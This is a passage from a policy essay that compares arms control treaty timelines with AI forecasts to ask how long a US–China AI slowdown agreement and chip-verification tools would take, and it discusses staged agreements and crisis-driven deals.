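| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1963 | None required | 9 years to signature |
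| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1996 | None, as it isn't in force | 42 years to signature |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | About 1972 | About 14 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | Under 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1993 | 1997 | 29 years |

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a moratorium on a new technology. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted the bombs banned before inspections began and refused to give up its veto.

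The Baruch Plan failed because the two sides couldn't agree on who should give something up first, even though Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger less than a year before Baruch spoke. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. China, whose computing power the Hindustan Times article puts at a seventh of America's, could raise a similar objection to an AI treaty that began by freezing both countries where they were.

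Crises seem to have mattered more than the passage of time. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that shocks, not years of abstract debate, brought about many turning points in technology control. Its example is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The final talks in Moscow in July 1963 took about ten days.

The negotiators finished so quickly because others had already done much of the work. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect nuclear tests, and the United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban two months before the crisis. The crisis made leaders willing to settle but didn't solve the inspection problem, so they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

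The other treaties needed a political change as well as time. Talks on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 1983 and succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Diplomats discussed chemical weapons in Geneva for two decades before the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections in 1987. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s made the subject urgent, and the end of the Cold War made agreement easier.

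None of these cases fully tests Tomasik's claim, because governments negotiated after at least one country already had the weapon. A better example of early action is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which countries agreed before armies used them widely, but these lasers had limited military value. The political scientist Ted Greenwood, cited by Tomasik, wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and could make while the agreement lasted. If that pattern holds, AI will be easy to restrict only if governments decide they don't want superintelligence.

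### How long the tools and the trust would take

The published estimates for AI verification are much shorter than these treaty timetables. MIRI thinks that inspectors could begin counting chips almost immediately, and Choussat and Khoja say the same about auditors inside companies. Harack and colleagues expect governments to need a few years of serious effort before they can verify rules on data centres. Suitable inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop, and replacing existing chips with them would take longer.

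Talks would add to this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years between the United States and China, and doesn't expect it to produce a single arms control treaty. Chips that take four years to develop would be ready after six years if engineers waited for two years of talks to end, but after four if they started work when the talks began.

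These estimates are uncertain. Most come from people who want verification to succeed, and no one has tested a complete system against a determined state. Scientists needed two decades to design the monitoring for nuclear tests, even though the physics stayed the same. AI developers keep changing how they train models, so some verification tools may be out of date before governments agree to use them.

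Trust is even harder to build on a schedule. The United States and Russia have negotiated over nuclear weapons for more than half a century, yet their last treaty limiting strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. That year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on whether governments could rebuild the old treaty-based approach now that there are three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes.

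Relations over AI have not steadily improved either. In September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models. China's commerce ministry said the method was standard in the industry, and Chinese state media described Amodei's slowdown proposal as a ploy to delay China. Several more years of such accusations would reduce trust between the two countries.

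### What can go wrong while governments wait

People find it hard to act on distant dangers, and as Shulman and Armstrong recognised, AI's everyday benefits make early restrictions even harder to justify. Politicians may therefore be reluctant to act until the danger is obvious enough to win votes, and by then most of the lead time may be gone.

Raising the alarm early can also start the arms race it is meant to prevent. A friend of Tomasik's warned him that hearing about AI arms races might lead governments to start one sooner. Tomasik thought the risk was small because the idea of very powerful AI was already too well known to contain.

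The same worry influenced people who funded AI safety work. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, told the interviewer Liron Shapira that several people at Open Philanthropy had advised him and his brother in 2020 not to speak to the US government. They feared that officials would ignore the risks and start a Manhattan Project. The brothers spoke to a few junior officials, most of whom thought the danger far-fetched but worrying if true. This is one person's recollection, and junior officials don't decide whether a country races.

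Some evidence suggests that lead time could instead encourage a buildup. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, though Katzke and Futerman note that the idea had not yet had much influence on American military and industrial policy. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the United States and China are investing ever more in AI because it could greatly increase their power. Governments have so far responded more to the promise of AI than to warnings about it, but this doesn't prove the warnings caused the investment.

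Secrecy could slow a panicked buildup as well as make it less safe. Nick Bostrom has argued that competing teams would not share discoveries about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they wouldn't share discoveries about making it more capable either, and he was unsure whether the slowdown or the loss of safety would be larger.

Chips and methods also spread during a long wait. If the stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be almost 100 times as large in five years. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train will take about 1.7 × 10^21 in ten years. One H100 running at half its peak rate could train it in 39 days.

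No one knows whether either trend will last that long. Still, the calculation shows that ten years of talks without chip controls could make verification much harder. If a government registers chips from the start, the same ten years can help, because most of the hidden older chips will wear out.

### A disaster followed by a deal between leaders

Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect a disaster to come before any agreement. They published *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty* in 2026, drawing on interviews with senior negotiators. In the interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects an incident in which AI kills many people, and imagines a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He thinks Trump would then meet Xi directly and demand that both countries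 stop.

The negotiators' experience is good evidence about the Senate. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 1999 the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty won less than half. Their experience is weaker evidence that there will be an AI disaster, or that leaders would respond to one by cooperating. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, offers some support for the second point. He said in the Hindustan Times article that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

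The brothers call such an event an "AI Chernobyl". After the real Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents in just five months, and it took effect that October. But the convention only requires countries to report accidents that could affect others, and doesn't limit the number or type of reactors they build. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is about as ambitious, and they agreed on it without a disaster on that scale.

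A deal between leaders would be quicker than a treaty because it could avoid a Senate vote, but it would be easier to abandon. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran three years later, after a change of president. Congress would still have to pass a law to stop companies from training models.

A shock can also produce a buildup. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans concluded that their rival was ahead and spent more on missiles and science. The Cuban crisis showed both sides that they might die and was followed by a treaty, but it also strengthened Soviet leaders' determination to match the American missile force. An AI accident might bring governments together, though probably not if each side blamed the other for it. A sudden Chinese or American breakthrough probably wouldn't bring them together either.

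Timing is the most serious weakness of relying on a disaster to prompt a halt. The first large AI disaster might be one that people can't recover from. Jeremie Harris also says that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist today. Even after a recoverable disaster, a leader who demanded a halt right away would have to accept weak checks or wait while the pressure to act faded. Harris and his brother therefore want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools beforehand.

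### How much time the forecasts leave

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than 20 years. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047. The survey set a high standard for AGI, requiring AI to outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating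 progress.

The table compares these dates with the treaty and tool timetables above, counting from December 2026 and assuming that work begins at once.

| Forecast | Time left | What could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher, March 2028 | 15 months | Auditors and the start of chip registration |
| Weakly general AI, August 2028 | 20 months | The same, and perhaps the first results of US–China talks |
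| First general AI system, October 2032 | Almost 6 years | Inference-only chips, but not a treaty that took as long as the one on intermediate-range missiles |
| AGI by the expert median, 2050 | About 23 years | A treaty that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not one that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention |

None of these forecasts is for superintelligence, which could follow AGI within months or take many more years. The forecasters also see an even chance of a date earlier than their median, so a government that waited until the early 2040s to start would be betting on the later half of the range.

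Only the slowest forecast gives governments anything like the decades Tomasik had in mind. Lead time begins when governments recognise the danger, and their behaviour in 2026 suggests they have only partly done so.

Governments could also lengthen the lead time. On a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a way to delay superintelligence. He and his co-authors think a delay is necessary if the benefits of advanced AI are to outweigh the disruption. A modest first restriction, such as Larsen and Dean's cap on research computing, could provide some of the time needed to negotiate a stricter one.

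### Agreements in stages

If there is too little time for a complete treaty, governments can start with steps that need less trust. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building, a first stage without verification or enforcement. Perry World House suggests starting where AI and nuclear weapons meet, because cooperation may be easier there than elsewhere in either field. It notes that concern about AI has already produced modest progress on nuclear risks outside the usual arms control talks.

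Another useful early stage would be to set up the technical bodies both countries still lack, since every later stage depends on them. Asia Society adds that these bodies would need enough authority to sustain an agreement.

Keeping small promises can build the confidence needed for larger ones. As an invented example, suppose the United States thinks there is a 50% chance that China intends to keep an agreement. A country that intended to keep it would pass every early stage, and one that intended to cheat would pass each stage 60% of the time. American confidence would rise to 62.5% after one successful stage and to about 74% after two, which would exceed the 68% needed in the earlier example of a trust dilemma.

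A staged agreement works only if its early stages are difficult for a cheat. A country planning to break its word later could easily attend meetings and report a few accidents, so passing those stages would prove almost nothing. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips at one large data centre would reveal more. The agreement also has to settle who moves first, which is where the Baruch Plan failed. The two countries could each open one site on the same day, though the United States has far more sites to hide things in and might have to open more.

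R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* objects to this whole approach. It favours continuous talks and voluntary norms but says American negotiators should avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics, because the United States might restrain itself while China didn't. Its model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which it says was valuable for communication, not for producing treaties. But the hotline agreement came only two months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so a channel for talking didn't prevent a binding limit. The concern about one-sided restraint is more persuasive against early limits on training than against joint tests of inspection equipment, which wouldn't slow either country down.

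Governments can do much of the preparation without any agreement. The United States could register its own chips, pay people to try to break prototype network taps, and pass a law that allows a temporary halt. China could do the same. Officials on both sides could also draft a text under which each country's limits take effect only when the other's do, a form of the conditional commitment that Katzke and Futerman describe. After a crisis, leaders would have a draft to sign and devices to install. The negotiators of 1963 similarly had a proposal from the year before.

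Such preparations could alarm the other side. With a chip register, a government would know which chips it could seize for a national project, and a law that lets officials halt companies could help them take control of those companies' models. Each country could reduce the suspicion by letting the other's scientists watch the tests and publishing the designs of the inspection devices. Reassuring a rival about the register would be harder, because neither country could share it without the risks to secrecy that Daley describes.
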